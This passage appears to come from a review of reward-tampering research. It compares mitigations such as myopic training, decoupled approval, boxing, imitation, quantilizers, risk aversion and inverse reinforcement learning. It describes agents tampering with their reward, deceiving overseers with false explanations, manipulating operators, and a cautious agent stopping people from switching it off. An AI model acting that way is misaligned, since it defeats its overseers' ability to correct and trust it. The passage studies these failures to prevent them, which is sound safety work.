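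The REALab agents trained on approval without decoupling had already shown this weakness. Like MONA agents, they optimized one step at a time, but they still moved the blocks when they got close. Decoupling reduced the policy-gradient agent's tampering from 18 percent of episodes to 6 percent. The two methods therefore complement each other, since one-step training removes the reward for preparing to tamper and decoupling can remove the immediate reward for tampering.

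Neither idea prevents an agent from gaining by deceiving the overseer about the action under review. Designers could ask the agent to explain why its action is useful, which might help the overseer but would also let the agent mislead them. In the terminology of decoupled approval, a persuasive false explanation is self-aggrandizing because it raises the rating of only the action it explains.

These methods also change only what training rewards, so a model might still tamper because of habits it learned from text or in other training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" of its own could pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

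### Other limits on a planning agent

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss several other designs to which their argument about planning agents might not apply, because each violates at least one of its assumptions. All of these designs also have weaknesses.

**Limited horizons.** When an agent's horizon is short, testing the tampering hypothesis can lose more reward than the agent expects to gain from it, contrary to the assumption that a test sacrifices little. In the earlier example, if the agent cares only about an episode of 20 steps, a test lowers its expected total by 0.17 points.

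The boxed myopic agent of Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter has a limited horizon and is confined to a sealed room, so anything it sets in motion outside would come too late to affect the reward it is maximizing. This undermines the assumption that some plan would give the agent lasting control over its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe it as the first reinforcement learning algorithm they know of that, in the limit, is indifferent to gaining power in the outside world.

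But the agent could still gain by manipulating the operator or altering the computer's memory, if doing so raised its reward before the episode ended. The box therefore limits how far tampering can go but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Kumar and colleagues also expect isolation to be difficult in the real world, where agents have to interact with their human supervisors.

An agent trained by imitation copies a demonstrator and doesn't plan to get reward, so the assumption that it rationally weighs the costs and benefits of experiments doesn't apply. In REALab, imitators that received their demonstrations through a secure channel tampered in 8 percent of episodes, close to the accidental rate. When the demonstrations were instead encoded in movable blocks, the imitators' scores fell to between a quarter and half of what they had been. Uesato and colleagues attribute this drop largely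 to random movements that shifted the blocks, so that the agents read and copied the wrong actions. Imitation can therefore remove the incentive to tamper but leave the agent vulnerable to corrupted feedback.

Imitation also doesn't train a model to outperform its demonstrator. Developers who want better performance can add reinforcement learning, as they do with language models, but this brings back the reward process and the incentive to tamper with it.

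A quantilizing agent chooses at random among good options, whereas the argument assumes an agent that pursues the most rewarding plan. Designers might start with the plans a person would consider and have the agent pick at random from the top 1 percent. If one human plan in 100,000 involves tampering, each choice has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on such a plan, even if all such plans rank at the top. But at that maximum rate, an agent that makes 1,000 independent choices has about a 63 percent chance of tampering at least once.

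How well a quantilizer protects against tampering depends on the options it chooses among. Everitt and colleagues describe a world in which one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. Making an ordinary agent act randomly some of the time doesn't help, because most actions lead to the corrupt state. A quantilizer that chooses between the two states, rather than among the actions, ends up in the corrupt one only half the time. Farquhar and colleagues object that the right set of options and the right cutoff are difficult to choose in practice.

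A risk-averse agent may refuse a test that would raise its expected reward. Suppose it judges each plan by the least favorable hypothesis it takes seriously. In the earlier example, honest work is worth 0.6n over n steps under either hypothesis, but testing is worth only 0.6 × (n − 1) if the intended reading is right. This agent therefore never tests, however long its horizon. The argument assumes that an agent weighs the possible loss from testing against the possible gain, which this agent doesn't do.

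The agent will also refuse useful experiments that might fail. Caution can even lead it to interfere with the reward process. If the agent takes seriously the hypothesis that people are about to switch it off, the cautious choice may be to stop them.

In **inverse reinforcement learning**, the agent infers the goal from people's behavior instead of from a reward signal. If the designers give it a correct account of how behavior reflects goals, they rule out the tampering reading from the start, so the assumption that the agent has no large bias against that reading no longer holds. But Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that approximate solutions to assistance games such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can fail in much the same way as reward-based agents.

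Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states. In the second state, the robot always perceives the person as trying to stay, whatever the person does. The person may want to stay but fail half the time, or may want to leave and succeed half the time while the robot's perception is faulty. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the person's behavior in the first state gives no evidence of which state they prefer. If the robot considers faulty perception less likely, it stays in the second state forever, which is the worst outcome if the person wanted to leave. With decoupled feedback, the robot could ask about the second state while in the first, where its perception works.
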